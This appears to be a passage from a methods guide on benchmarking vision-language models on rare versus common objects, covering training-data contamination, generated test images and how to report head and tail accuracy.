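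A CLIP model trained on LAION scored 67.65% on ImageNet pictures with near-copies in its training data and 53.54% on the rest. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, since pictures that many websites copy may also show their subjects more clearly. Near-copies affect the measured gap between common and rare objects if one group has a larger share of them. For example, if near-copies add 14 points to accuracy, and 10% of the pictures of common objects have them but none of the pictures of rare objects do, the gap would widen by 1.4 points.

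Apparent leaks of test data into training data need checking. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found the same warning signs in medical models and in BLIP-2, a general model that is very unlikely to have trained on the medical questions. The suspicious image matches turned out to be similar scans of different patients.

Checking closed models for leakage requires another method. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) changes the content of test items and checks whether the model can still answer them. This method consistently identified open models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test data. New photographs are a simpler protection, provided that both the rare and the common objects get them. If only the photographs of rare objects are new, models keep any advantage from leakage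 on the common ones.

### Generated pictures of rare cases

When a combination is too rare for benchmark builders to find enough photographs, they can use an image generator, but the generator may draw rare things badly. Ogata and colleagues generated 1,600 pictures of animals with specified shapes, textures and patterns, and only 1,103 passed a manual check. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) needed pictures that contradict expectations, and getting one that fitted the question and answer sometimes took hundreds of attempts.

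The same study also found that more realistic pictures from a newer generator could make the task harder. If the rare cases are generated and the common ones are photographs, the gap will include any effect of picture style. The common cases should therefore come from the same generator as the rare ones, with the same kind of prompt and manual checks.

Builders should also record where each picture came from. In the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, web images make up 47.5% of the full set and 62.3% of the harder part, so the higher share of web images could partly explain the lower scores on the harder part. A smaller set of real photographs of rare cases would show whether the results from generated pictures also hold for real ones.

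### What to report

The main results are head accuracy, tail accuracy and the gap between them, each with its margin of error. A curve of accuracy over frequency also shows whether the loss is gradual or begins only below a certain count. On the GQA-OOD curve, each point covers all answers up to a given rarity, so neighbouring points share most of their questions. Separate frequency bands are easier to interpret, as in this invented example with 400 questions per band:

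| Training examples of the object | Accuracy with the image (%) | Accuracy without the image (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 61 | 30 | 31 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 70 | 34 | 36 |
| More than 100,000 | 76 | 40 | 36 |

Accuracy with the image rises by 31 points from the rarest band to the most common. It also rises by 15 points without the image, so up to about half of the gap could come from common answers being easier to guess. Each score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to compare the two ends of the curve but not always two neighbouring bands.

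All the bands should have the same mix of question types and object sizes. Otherwise, differences in that mix will partly account for the changes in accuracy along the curve. Publishing each model's answer to every question lets other researchers make paired comparisons and recalculate scores when someone corrects a label.
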